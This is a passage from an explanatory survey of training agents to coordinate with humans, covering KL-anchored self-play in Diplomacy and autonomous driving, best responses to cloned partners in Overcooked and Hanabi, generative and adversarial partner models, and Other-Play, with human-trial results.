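1. Sample up to 30 likely moves for each player from a network that proposes moves.
2. In each simulated round, draw a value of $\lambda$ for every player. In most turns the values are 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, all equally likely.
3. Give each player the anchored policy for its $\lambda$, based on the average rewards so far, and sample a move from it.
4. Update every move's average reward against the moves that the others chose, and go back to step 2 for the next round.
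5. After the last round, play the agent's own move with a fixed low $\lambda$ of 0.0001.

If one move is worth a percentage point more of the total score to a player than another, the formula multiplies the odds of choosing it by only 1.1 at $\lambda = 0.1$. At $\lambda = 0.0001$, it multiplies them by $e^{100}$, so the player is close to a pure maximiser. On the first turn, Bakhtin and colleagues used larger values of $\lambda$ and had the agent play at 0.01, which made its openings more varied and more human.

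In the driving game, an agent does better with a lower $\lambda$ than its partner's. If both drivers use $\lambda = 0.5$, they choose the same side 87% of the time. An agent that expects such a partner but chooses with $\lambda = 0.1$ almost always keeps left, and matches the partner 93% of the time. However, mixing $\lambda$ values does not guarantee that the population settles on keeping left. If half the simulated drivers have $\lambda = 0.5$ and half have $\lambda = 0.1$, a population that keeps left only 22% of the time is stable.

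Bakhtin and colleagues prove that players with any $\lambda$ in the mixture are no-regret learners for their own penalised reward. In two-player zero-sum games, the players' policies also converge to the single equilibrium of the penalised game. Diplomacy has seven players, so only the no-regret result applies to it.

Bakhtin and colleagues trained an agent called Diplodocus, using DiL-piKL in place of the step where DORA approximates an equilibrium. The agent plays against itself, and its networks learn to predict the resulting policies and values, while the anchor stays fixed. The team trained two versions, "Low" with penalty weights of 0.0001 and 0.1, and "High" with 0.01 and 0.1.

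### The tournament with people

Bakhtin and colleagues organised 200 games without communication, each with six people and one program. The 62 participants ranged from beginners to experts and knew that one player was a program, but not which one. Four programs played 50 games each: the two versions of Diplodocus, DORA, and BRBot, which had trained to play a best response to the clone.

| Player | Average score | Games | Rank by Elo rating |
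|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 50 | 1 |
| Best-ranked person | 25% ± 6% | 13 | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 50 | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4% | 50 | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3% | 50 | 32 |

An average player would score 14.3%. The ranking covers the 43 people and programs that played at least five games. The Elo rating adjusts for the strength of their opponents and for the country they played. The ± figures are standard errors.

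The gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is 14 points, nearly three times its standard error of 5. This is good evidence that human data helped, although the two agents' training differed in more than the penalty. The gap between Diplodocus-High and BRBot is 4 points, less than its standard error, and Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the tournament alone does not show which of the two is better. The tournament also does not show that Diplodocus is better than the best people. Two participants had higher averages, 35% over only two games and 29% over only one. Roughly the first 80 games also tended to end too early, because the contractor running them misapplied the rule for ending a game.

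The tournament's results agree with those from the mixed population of programs, where Diplodocus was about ten points ahead of BRBot, with standard errors of 1 point. Three expert players reviewed tournament games without knowing which agent was which. All three judged a Diplodocus agent to be the strongest and chose a Diplodocus agent as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

### Half an hour of human driving

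Driving, unlike Diplomacy, has no agreed scoring formula. In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) rewarded agents only for reaching a destination, with a reward of 1, and relied on the anchor to encourage other aspects of good driving. The anchor was a policy trained to imitate 30 minutes of human driving, taken from 200 nine-second scenes that Waymo's cars had recorded in real traffic. They trained agents by self-play in these scenes and tested them in 10,000 others. In the main test, the agent controlled one vehicle while all the others repeated their recorded movements.

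| Agent | Reached the goal | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 44.0% | 14.4% | 19.1% |
| Self-play | 67.4% | 27.3% | 7.0% |
| Self-play with anchor | 76.3% | 14.7% | 9.3% |
| Trained among recorded drivers, with anchor | 72.7% | 11.4% | 11.9% |

Anchoring self-play to human play nearly halved its collisions. The clone collided about as often as the anchored agent, but it left the road twice as often and reached far fewer goals. Cornelisse and Vinitsky conclude that self-play prepares an agent for recorded drivers better than training among them does. This holds for reaching the goal and staying on the road, but not for collisions, which were 14.7% after self-play and 11.4% after training among recorded drivers.

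More than 70% of the vehicles in these scenes never cross another vehicle's path. In the training scenes where paths did cross, plain self-play agents collided with recorded traffic 40–65% of the time, while anchored agents' collision rate stayed within about 5 to 8 percentage points of their rate when driving among copies of themselves. Cornelisse and Vinitsky, based on videos, attribute the difference to the anchored agents driving more like humans and keeping a greater distance from other cars.

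### Reversing the divergence

The Diplomacy agents used $\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$ as the penalty, but Cornelisse and Vinitsky used $\text{KL}(\tau\,\|\,\pi)$, which equals a constant minus $\sum_a \tau(a)\log\pi(a)$. Their penalty therefore has the same form as the cloning term in observationally augmented self-play, except that the actions come from the clone, in the situations the agent reaches, rather than from the records.

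For a single decision, the best policy under the reversed penalty is

$$\pi(a) = \frac{\lambda\,\tau(a)}{\mu - Q(a)},$$

provided that the anchor takes every action with some probability. The number $\mu$ is larger than every $Q(a)$, and its value makes the probabilities add up to 1. An action's probability now falls in inverse proportion to $\mu - Q(a)$, much more slowly than under the exponential formula. The following figures are for a choice between two actions with $\lambda = 0.2$.

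| Action | Clone's probability | With $\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$ | With $\text{KL}(\tau\,\|\,\pi)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth 1 more than the alternative | 0.1% | 13% | 80% |
| Worth 1 less than the alternative | 10% | 0.07% | 1.7% |

The reversed penalty leaves an agent freer to take good actions that people rarely choose, but it also preserves more of the clone's mistakes. This may be one reason the anchored agents left the road more often than plain self-play agents. Cornelisse and Vinitsky found that the off-road rate rose as they strengthened the penalty, and took this as a sign that the agents were copying some of the clone's poor actions.

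Reversing the direction of the divergence does not remove the wrong convention in the driving game. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a second stable policy remains, which keeps left 22% of the time instead of 2%. Jacob and colleagues used one direction in their tree search and the other in their Diplomacy algorithm, and did not find the choice critical.

### A larger anchor

A clone trained on 30 minutes of driving is a crude guide to unusual situations. *SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger anchor, a SMART model, which predicts each road user's next short movement from past ones, much as a language model predicts the next word. The anchor takes the whole scene as input, while the agent observes only what is within 50 metres. After a billion steps of self-play, the agent drives without the anchor, using a network of about 65,000 parameters.

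Chang and colleagues combined a penalty $\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$ with an extra reward of $\alpha\log\tau(a)$ for each action. In a game with one decision, the result is a policy proportional to

$$\tau(a)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\,e^{Q(a)/\beta}.$$

The extra reward thus makes the anchor favour its more likely actions more strongly. If $\alpha = \beta$, an anchor that keeps left 70% of the time has the same effect as one that keeps left 84% of the time.

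They measured realism with a test that Waymo devised, which scores how closely simulated movements match the distribution of recorded ones.

| Method | Realism score |
|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 0.710 |
| Self-play with a small human anchor | 0.716 |
| SPACeR | 0.741 |
| SMART | 0.720 |
| SMART with further training in simulation (CAT-K) | 0.766 |

The better anchor improved realism more clearly than the small one did, but the best imitation model still scored higher. Chang and colleagues stress that their agents run about ten times as fast as the imitation models, which matters if a company needs millions of simulated drivers to test its cars. In the main experiments, pedestrians and cyclists followed their recorded paths even during training, so the agents also gained some experience with human movement from outside the anchor.

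### More simulation and little human data

Cornelisse and colleagues (2026), whose "spiced self-play" needed only half an hour of human driving, again used a small clone but far more simulation. They trained clones on 10 minutes to 30 hours of driving, using only the movements of the recording car, which an expert drove. They then froze a clone and trained an agent from scratch for 20 billion steps, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. The penalty was $0.075\,\text{KL}(\tau\,\|\,\pi)$, averaged over the situations that the agent itself reached. A clone can therefore influence the agent in situations outside the records, although its predictions there are partly guesses.

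The main test used 10,000 new scenes. In each one, the agent drove the car that had recorded the scene, while the surrounding traffic replayed recorded human driving. Cornelisse and colleagues count a collision as the agent's fault if the other vehicle was in front and the agent was moving toward it.

| Method | Human driving data | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
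| Self-play | none | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Spiced self-play | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| Spiced self-play | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Spiced self-play | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Spiced self-play | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| SMART | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 17.9% | 16.8% |
| SMART | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |

With 30 minutes of data, the agent caused fewer than half as many collisions as the imitation model trained on 52 days. The share of collisions with a change in speed above 15 miles per hour, where the risk of serious injury rises steeply, also fell from 23.3% for plain self-play to 2.0% for an anchored agent. The clone that served as its anchor completed only 37% of its trips without an accident, so the agent had learned to disregard much of what the clone did.

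However, all the anchored agents left the road about twice as often as plain self-play agents. With 30 minutes of human data, this cancelled almost all the gain from fewer collisions. The agent reached its goal without colliding or leaving the road in 96.8% of scenes, compared with 96.7% without human data. With 10 minutes of data, the figure was 94.1%.

With 10 minutes of data, at-fault collisions fell, but total collisions rose from 2.7% to 3.9% because collisions that did not count as the agent's fault rose from 0.6% to 2.5%. One likely reason is that anchored agents drive more slowly and wait for others. In the 30-minute comparison, they averaged 64 steps to finish a trip, against 38 for plain self-play. A replayed driver follows the recorded path whatever happens, so it will run into a car that is slower than the one in the recording. A real driver would often brake, but hesitant driving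 can cause rear-end collisions on real roads too.

The anchored agents scored 0.725 for realism, compared with 0.680 for plain self-play and 0.755 for the imitation model. More human data did not raise the anchored agents' score, and Cornelisse and colleagues suspect that the quality of the clone limits it.

### Harder scenes and drivers who react

For a harder test, Cornelisse and colleagues chose the 200 scenes in which the recording car's path crossed those of others most often. They tested the agents in these scenes among replayed humans and also among simple programmed drivers that follow a fixed path but keep a safe gap to the car ahead. The table shows at-fault collisions, with standard errors of 0.3 to 0.5 points.

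| Method | Human driving data | Among replayed humans | Among programmed drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | none | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| Spiced self-play | 10 minutes | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| Spiced self-play | 30 minutes | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| Spiced self-play | 3 hours | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| Spiced self-play | 30 hours | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| SMART | 52 days | 2.7% | not tested |

With 30 minutes to 30 hours of data, the anchored agents caused collisions in 2.1–2.8% of runs. Cornelisse and colleagues write that their agents keep the same lead over the other methods in these scenes, but the agent with 30 minutes of data only matches SMART. The advantage over plain self-play is smaller among drivers who can react than among replayed humans, and it nearly vanishes with 3 hours of data.

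Replays are also a weak substitute for people because an agent can learn to fit them. Agents that Cornelisse and colleagues trained directly among replayed humans had at-fault collision rates of 0.2–0.3%, lower than any anchored agent in the main test, even though the replayed humans never responded to them. A low collision rate among replays therefore shows that an agent can fit its driving around human movements. It does not show that people would understand the agent or that they and the agent could settle who goes first.

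The 30-minute figure also excludes some of the human data the agents used. For the self-play scenes, Cornelisse and colleagues took road maps, starting positions and destinations from up to 50,000 recordings, about 125 hours of traffic. With only 10 scenes and the same 30-minute anchor, the at-fault collision rate was 14% instead of 0.7%. Such information is easier to collect than clean records of how people drive, but the agents still learn from it where people go.

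The growth in simulated experience may have mattered more than the anchor. In 2024, plain self-play agents trained on 200 scenes collided with replayed humans in 27.3% of test runs. In 2026, agents trained on many more scenes and steps, also without a human anchor, collided in 2.7%. The setups differ, since the earlier agents controlled a random vehicle and had no penalty for collisions beyond removal from the scene. Still, a drop this large suggests that much of the earlier trouble with human traffic came from too little practice rather than incompatible conventions.

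### Rewards written by hand

GIGAFLOW, a driving system from 2025, used no human driving data. Cornelisse and colleagues report that its designers tuned nine reward terms by hand and randomised many features of the simulation to obtain careful, natural driving. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) cites its best-known result, more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents in which a car collided or left the road. GIGAFLOW achieved this among copies of itself, so the result is weak evidence of how it drives among unfamiliar agents. But it also scored 92 to 99 out of 100 on three sets of routes in CARLA, a simulator with programmed traffic.

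Sisask and colleagues tried to build a similar system for the Estonian city of Tartu. They rewarded agents for reaching waypoints, staying near the centre of the lane and driving smoothly, and penalised them for collisions and for running red lights. Following GIGAFLOW, they gave each simulated driver its own random weights for most of these terms, so that some drivers put avoiding collisions above everything else and others gave it little weight. This gives an agent varied partners without any human data.

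Their model that was better at completing routes scored only 17 to 29 on the same CARLA routes. Some of its failures show how hard it is to put traffic rules into a reward. The simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction, and the agent learned to swerve into the oncoming lane to drive around it. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected, and most of the others arose because CARLA defines a violation differently. The agent also got no reward for stopping at stop signs, because the map did not distinguish them from the far more common yield signs. It generally stopped only when another vehicle was coming, and in 14% of 117 violations it created a dangerous situation by not stopping.

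Sisask and colleagues cannot fully explain why GIGAFLOW ran so few red lights, because as far as they know it modelled the lights and the penalty much as they did. GIGAFLOW was about ten times larger and trained on CARLA's own maps, so hand-written rewards may work better than their attempt suggests.

In the anchored objective, the term $\lambda\log\tau(a)$ serves the same purpose as these hand-written rewards. If the recorded driver never swerves around a red light, the clone has no examples of swerving to copy, and the designer does not have to foresee the trick. But the clone can learn only from its records, and half an hour of driving may include few red lights and no stop signs.

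## What happens when an agent is trained against an imitated partner?

Most of the anchored agents trained with copies of themselves, and the clone only supplied a penalty. A designer can instead use a frozen clone as the training partner, and use reinforcement learning to find the policy that gets the highest reward with it. Because the clone never changes, this is an ordinary single-agent task.

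Training against an imitated partner doesn't assume that the partners play an equilibrium. People often play badly, so their habits may not form one. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) contrast their approach with Lerer and Peysakhovich's on this point in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. In the village where everyone hunts on three days in ten, an agent that trains against a copy of a villager learns to hunt every day, which earns more than imitating the villagers.

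The method relies on the clone being accurate. Write $\rho$ for the real partner's policy and $\hat\rho$ for the clone's, $\pi^*$ for the best response to the real partner and $\hat\pi$ for the best response to the clone. If $\delta(\pi) = |V(\pi,\rho) - V(\pi,\hat\rho)|$ is the clone's error about how well a policy $\pi$ would do, then

$$V(\pi^*,\rho) - V(\hat\pi,\rho) \le \delta(\pi^*) + \delta(\hat\pi).$$

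With the clone, $\hat\pi$ scores at least as well as $\pi^*$, so if $\pi^*$ scores higher with the real partner, at least one of the two policies must score differently with the clone than with the partner. These differences can be large even when the clone fits its records well, because either policy may lead the partner into situations that the records don't contain.

### Overcooked with a cloned cook

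Carroll and colleagues tested the method in a simplified version of Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, and serve it on a plate, which earns the pair 20 points. The researchers designed five small kitchens. In one, the cooks share a ring-shaped corridor and collide if they go round in opposite directions. In another, neither cook can make a soup alone.

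For each kitchen, they recorded 12 to 17 usable games between pairs of people, split the games into two halves and trained a clone on each half. One clone became the agent's training partner. The other was the human proxy, which stood in for people and which the agent met only in the test. Because they had so few games, they gave the clones 64 hand-picked features, such as the distance to the nearest onion, and made each clone take a random action whenever it had been stuck in one place for three steps.

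Agents that trained with a competent clone from the start tended to let it do all the cooking. In four of the five kitchens, the researchers therefore began with self-play and gradually replaced the agent's copy of itself with the clone.

Self-play agents scored far lower with the human proxy than with copies of themselves, and struggled to match a plain behaviour clone. Agents trained against the clone scored higher with the proxy, but still lower than a reference agent trained with the proxy itself.

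Sixty people recruited online then each played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agents trained against the clone scored significantly higher than self-play agents (p = 0.01) and agents from a group of three that had trained together (p < 0.01). They led in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of the other two types in the remaining two. In some kitchens, a person and an agent scored higher than two people did. These results exclude 41 games in which the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way. With those games included, the lead over self-play is narrowly short of significance at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.06).

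Agents trained against the clone had a smaller lead over self-play agents when paired with people than with the proxy, probably because people adapt. In one kitchen, the self-play agents always carried soup along the same route, even when a person was in the way, and people learned to step aside. In the ring-shaped corridor, self-play agents usually kept to one direction and collided with the person until the person gave way. Agents trained against the clone could lead or follow. But the clone never adapted, so these agents could not learn to make use of a partner's adaptation.

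The clone may also have helped simply because it behaved erratically and took the agent into more situations. Carroll and colleagues doubt this, because agents that had trained in a group also did badly, as did planning programs that can cope with any situation. But three agents that train together are not a very varied group, so their poor results are weak evidence.

### When the clone is wrong

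An agent that learns a best response to a clone also learns to exploit the clone's mistakes. Suppose an ordinary action is worth 1 point, and the agent also has 20 actions that people rarely take and that are worth 0. The clone was trained on few examples of how people respond to these rare actions, so its responses to them are unreliable. If each rare action has an independent 10% chance of getting a response that makes it look worth 1.5 points, at least one will look better than the ordinary action 88% of the time. The agent will then choose that action and earn 0 points with a real person.

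Carroll and colleagues' planning agent shows how much can depend on having an accurate model of the partner. In two kitchens, the agent computed a nearly optimal plan from a model of its partner's moves. It did well when the model was the same proxy it then played with. When it planned with the other clone instead, it often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game.

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, found a possible case of exploitation in Hanabi. They trained a clone to imitate the players in about 240,000 two-player games from BoardGameArena. Two copies of the clone averaged 19.72 out of 25 together, while an agent trained as a best response to the clone averaged 23.19 with it. They consider this score suspiciously high for such a weak partner, and suggest that the agent may have overfitted to the clone's imperfections.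 The score alone isn't proof, because a strong player can also raise a weaker partner's score without exploiting its flaws.

### Three repairs in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues first made the clone stronger by having it search before each move, because an agent that practises with a weak clone doesn't learn to work with good players. A separate network estimates which hidden cards the player is likely to hold, given the game so far. For each decision, the program samples hands from these estimates, tries every legal move and plays out the resulting games, 10,000 in all. It then weights each move by $\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$, the anchored formula from Diplomacy, where $\tau$ is the original clone and $Q(a)$ is the average score after move $a$.

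To represent players of different skill, they drew $\lambda$ from ranges centred on 1, 2, 5 and 10, with lower values for stronger players. They generated 250,000 games this way, which took 500 graphics processors 42 hours. They then trained a new network to imitate the play in these games, with the skill level as an extra input. Two copies of this network averaged 21.81 at the weakest level and 22.66 at the strongest.

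They then trained a best response to the improved model, but kept it close to human habits. An ordinary learner of this type estimates the score $Q(a)$ that it can expect after each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. This one takes the action with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + \lambda\log\tau(a),$$

with $\lambda = 0.1$. An action that people take once in a thousand times therefore starts about 0.7 points behind one that they almost always take. In the example with 20 unusual actions, the clone's lucky guesses created a false advantage of only 0.5 points, so this agent would keep to the ordinary action. With the improved model as its partner, the trained agent averaged between 22.99 and 23.34, depending on the model's skill level.

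The last repair applies during play with people, who may lead the agent into positions it has never practised. The agent searches before each move, with its own trained policy as the anchor and $\lambda = 2$. A predicted gain of one point can overturn the trained policy's preference only if the policy makes the preferred move no more than about 1.6 times as likely as the alternative. A predicted gain of ten points can overturn a preference of 148 to 1. Search therefore rarely changes the agent's move because of small differences in the estimates, but it can prevent a disastrous move.

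### The Hanabi trials with people

Hu and colleagues recruited 56 testers, from newcomers to experts. Each played with a human expert, with the plain best response to the clone, and with the agent that had all three repairs. The players used random names so that testers could not tell which partners were programs. A team that made three mistakes scored 0.

| Testers | With a human expert | With the plain best response | With the repaired agent |
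|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.5 ± 1.5 | 16.7 ± 1.3 | 17.2 ± 1.3 |
| 17 beginners | 9.1 ± 2.7 | 14.8 ± 2.4 | 14.5 ± 2.6 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.6 ± 2.3 | 19.5 ± 1.6 | 18.5 ± 1.8 |
| 14 experts | 23.1 ± 0.6 | 16.9 ± 2.4 | 19.3 ± 2.1 |

The ± figures are standard errors, and the top row includes two newcomers. Both agents averaged more than the human experts did, but the margins are not large compared with the errors. Experts did much better with each other than with either agent, probably because they share a few well-known conventions.

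The two agents were only 0.5 points apart, so this trial does not show that the repairs helped. If the plain best response had learned to exploit the clone, this barely lowered its scores with these testers. In a further trial, experts played up to 20 games each, alternating between the two agents. They averaged 22.2 points with the repaired agent and 21.2 with the plain one (p = 0.097), and reached a perfect score in 31.9% and 22.5% of games respectively (p = 0.058). Both differences favour the repairs, but neither reaches the usual threshold for significance. The researchers lacked the resources to test the repairs separately, so it is unclear which repair, if any, helped.

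### A generator of partners

Few tasks come with 240,000 recorded games, and a single clone can also merge the behaviour of different people. In the village where half the people always hunt and half always forage, the best response to such a clone is to hunt every day, which earns an average of 2.5 a day. If the agent meets the same villager for ten days, it could do better by hunting on the first day and then copying what the villager did that day. It would earn 50 with a hunter and 9 with a forager, an average of 2.95 a day. But it can only learn this from training partners who each behave consistently.

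Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, built a model called GAMMA that produces such partners. It is a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses data into a short code and reconstructs the data from it. The encoder $q$ turns a recorded game into a code $z$ of 16 numbers, which represents a player's style. The decoder $p$ predicts the player's next action from $z$ and the history $h_t$ of the game so far. Training maximises

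$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\left[\sum_t \log p(a_t \mid z, h_t)\right] - \beta\,\text{KL}\left(q(z \mid \text{game})\,\|\,N(0,I)\right).$$

The first term is behavioural cloning with the style as an extra input. The second term keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution $N(0,I)$, so a designer can draw a random $z$ and expect the decoder to turn it into a believable player. The agent then trains by reinforcement learning with a newly drawn partner in each game.

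The model can learn from simulated players, people or both. To use both, Liang and colleagues trained it on 100,000 games among self-play agents and then adjusted it with a few dozen human games. They also averaged the codes of the human games and drew new partners from around that average, so the agent practised with partners that played more like people.

They tested nine types of agent with 80 people in two Overcooked kitchens. One was Counter Circuit, from the original five. The other was a new kitchen, Multi-strategy Counter, where the cooks can make onion or tomato soup and a wrong ingredient can ruin the dish. The scores of five of these agent types show what the generator added.

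| The agent trained with | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|
| A single human clone | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| Partners generated from human games | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| Self-play agents trained to differ from each other | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| Partners generated from those agents' games | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| Partners generated from both sources | 91.1 | 93.1 |

With human games alone, the generator did better than a single clone in one kitchen and worse in the other, though the second difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). A few dozen games were probably too few to teach it a range of styles. Combining simulated and human games gave the best results in both kitchens. Liang and colleagues claim gains of 60% and 43% over the most competitive earlier methods, but the scores they report show gains of 20% and 9%, and the smaller gain is not significant (p = 0.43).

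Agents trained against a single clone did about as well in the end as those trained with generated partners when both were tested with a held-out clone. With people in Counter Circuit, however, they scored 53.5, against 91.1 for the best GAMMA agent. Testing only with the clone as a proxy for people would have missed much of this difference. Liang and colleagues explain that training against one clone teaches an agent to exploit clones, presumably because clones trained on similar data share weaknesses.

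Researchers still use cloned partners for testing, but some also check the results with people. Two 2026 papers do so in Overcooked. In *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, the new agent earned 22% to 47% more with people than an earlier method, HiPT. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* reports that scores with people were generally lower than scores between programs, and attributes this to the participants' varying experience with the game.

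### Searching for difficult partners

Drawing partners at random wastes practice on those the agent already plays well with. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GOAT, a method that trains an adversary to look for difficult partners.

In a cooperative game, an adversary that controls the partner's actions can easily lower the score by sabotaging the work. If the adversary must also play well with copies of itself, it can learn a handshake, such as an odd opening move, and cooperate only with partners who return it. An agent trained against saboteurs learns little about playing with people who want to cooperate.

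GOAT's adversary can only choose the code $z$ that goes into a frozen GAMMA generator. Because the generator learned from games between cooperating agents, the adversary should not be able to produce sabotage or handshakes. But the generator can still produce incompetent partners. When Chaudhary and colleagues rewarded an adversary only for low scores, it settled on players such as one that stood still in a corner.

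They therefore reward the adversary for what they call regret, the partner's score with a copy of itself minus its score with the agent:

$$V(\pi_P,\pi_P) - V(\pi_P,\pi_C).$$

Here $\pi_P$ is the generated partner and $\pi_C$ the agent in training. Suppose the generator can produce these three cooks.

| Partner | Score with a copy of itself | Score with the agent | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook with a familiar routine | 100 | 90 | 10 |
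| Cook with an unfamiliar routine | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Cook who stands in a corner | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary that minimises scores picks the cook in the corner, while one that maximises regret picks the cook with the unfamiliar routine. Once the agent has learned that routine, its regret falls and the adversary picks a different partner.

The partner's score with itself is an imperfect guide to what a good teammate could achieve with it. For example, two drivers who always give way at a narrow bridge will both wait forever and score 0. Regret measured against this score is never positive, even if the agent also stops at the bridge and needs to learn to go first. An adversary that looks for high regret would therefore not choose such drivers.

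In a trial with 40 people, Chaudhary and colleagues found that GOAT scored 38% more than the best earlier method in Multi-strategy Counter. In Counter Circuit, it did not differ significantly from GAMMA, perhaps because both were already close to the best possible score. The comparison used the GAMMA version trained only on simulated players, so it doesn't show whether GOAT would beat the version that also used human games. GOAT's own generator also learned from simulated players, so its partners are plausible in that they resemble cooperative programs. People may have habits that the adversary can never find.

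### A shared test with little human data

Scores from different trials are hard to compare because each trial recruits different people. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, set up a common test in Hanabi with human proxies as partners. They collected 147,621 games by players who follow a published set of conventions, but released only 3,079 (about 2%) for others to train on. The proxies stay on a server, and each entrant registers in advance for a single run of 1,000 games. This keeps entrants from training against the test partners and learning their quirks.

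Plain clones would have been poor test partners, even if trained on all the data. In three-player games with each other, they made repeated mistakes and scored 0 in 71% of games. The researchers improved them through self-play with a KL penalty, which cut this to 0.3%. The resulting proxies still predicted human moves nearly as well as the clones. Without the penalty, a three-player agent that started from the same clone averaged 6.9 with the proxies, compared with 18.9 for the clone. However, the researchers kept the other training settings fixed in this comparison, and they report that different settings avoided part of the decline.

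The table shows average scores with the proxies.

| Method | Human games used | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | none | 21.0 | not tested |
| Best response to a clone | released games | 19.4 | 11.9 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | none | 14.0 | 11.6 |
| Other-Play | none | 13.9 | 12.9 |
| Self-play with an anchor | released games | 12.8 | 14.0 |
| Self-play | none | 10.2 | 6.3 |
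| DeepSeek-R1 with written conventions | none | 9.9 | 14.6 |
| Clone | released games | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| Best response to a clone | all games | 22.6 | 18.8 |

Off-belief learning led the two-player test without using human data. It trains a series of policies with increasingly sophisticated reasoning. Dizdarević and colleagues conclude that existing methods make poor use of small human datasets. In the three-player test, the language model DeepSeek-R1 led the methods limited to the released games. However, it played only 100 games, and its lead over the anchored agent was small.

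The best response to a clone scored near the top with two players, even though the clone averaged only 2.1. With three players it fell behind anchored self-play. The comparison between these two methods is confounded because the anchored agents used a network with memory and the best responses did not. More data clearly helped. With a clone of all the games, the best response rose to 22.6 with two players and 18.8 with three, close to the proxies' own scores of 22.8 and 20.9.

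The two-player best response also did well without playing like a person. In held-out human games, it chose the same move as the human player 25% of the time, compared with 46% for the clone. This would be a problem if people found its moves confusing, which Hu and colleagues feared would happen with agents that exploit a clone. The challenge can't measure such confusion, because its partners are programs that don't lose patience or change how they play. Dizdarević and colleagues say the ultimate check on whether the proxies are realistic is to have them play with people.

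## Can agents prepare for partners they have never observed?

Cloning, anchoring and observationally augmented self-play all start from records of the partners or of people like them. A designer without such records has to guess how the partners came to behave as they do. They may have learned by the same method as the agent, or they may resemble agents that self-play could have produced. Each guess suggests a different way to train, and the result depends on how accurate the guess is.

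### Agreeing on a learning rule

In Other-Play, which Hu, Lerer and colleagues proposed in 2020, an agent practises with a copy of itself after a random shuffle of labels that the rules treat alike. A symmetry $\phi$ of a game is a relabelling of its states, observations and actions that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged. Swapping left and right in the driving game is a symmetry. If $\phi(\pi)$ is the policy $\pi$ under the new labels, Other-Play maximises

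$$J_{OP}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi^1,\phi^2}\left[J\left(\phi^1(\pi^1), \phi^2(\pi^2)\right)\right],$$

where each player gets a separate random symmetry in every game.

Take the ten levers again, nine of which pay 1 and one of which pays 0.9 when both players pull the same one. The symmetries shuffle the nine and leave the odd lever alone. A pair that always pulls lever 3 earns 1 in self-play, but after the shuffle the two players match only one time in nine. If each player pulls the odd lever with probability $p$, the Other-Play score is

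$$0.9\,p^2 + \frac{(1-p)^2}{9}.$$

This is highest at $p = 1$, where it equals 0.9, so two designers who both use Other-Play can expect their agents to both choose the odd lever.

Learning may still miss this maximum. Pulling the odd lever is better only if the partner pulls it with probability $p$ above 11%, where $0.9p$ exceeds $(1-p)/9$. An agent that starts by pulling all ten levers equally often pulls the odd one only 10% of the time, so it will drift toward the nine ordinary levers and end up earning 1/9. An agent whose starting policy happens to favour the odd lever slightly more will reach the maximum.

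Other-Play can also leave several equally good policies. Suppose a northern and a southern driver meet on two successive days and earn a point each day they choose the same side. On the first day, they match half the time. If they matched, they can both keep to that side the next day or both switch. If they didn't, they can both adopt the northern driver's side or both adopt the southern driver's. The four resulting policies all treat left and right alike and earn 1.5 points on average, the most that Other-Play allows. But if two training runs each pick one of the four at random, their agents match only half the time on the second day too, and earn 1 point on average. People would probably stay on the side that worked, but the objective doesn't favour staying. The designers need a further rule to break the tie, and *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* assumes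 that they have not agreed on one.

Off-belief learning, which led the two-player Hanabi test without human data, is another rule that designers could agree on. It trains a new policy to assume that all past actions came from a fixed reference policy and all future ones will come from the new policy. If the reference policy acts at random, a speaker's past symbols carry no information about the landmark, so the listener has no reason to respond to them and no private code can form. In Hanabi, a hint still carries its literal information about the cards, which the players can build on.

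### How exact must the agreement be?

Designers who agree to use Other-Play will still implement it differently. Wolski and colleagues found that such differences barely lowered cross-play scores in the cooperative game Yokai. They built 22 versions of the method, varying the type of network, the learning rate schedule, the starting weights and several other details, and trained eight pairs of agents with each version. They discarded the 11 versions with self-play scores below 5. For the other 11, the 95% confidence interval of the average cross-play score was 4.61 to 5.17 within a version and 4.75 to 4.94 across versions.

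Discarding weak versions seems fair, since a designer can check an agent's self-play score before releasing it. A more important limit is that the versions all used the same symmetries, though they differed in how the agents learned. Two teams working independently might list different symmetries.

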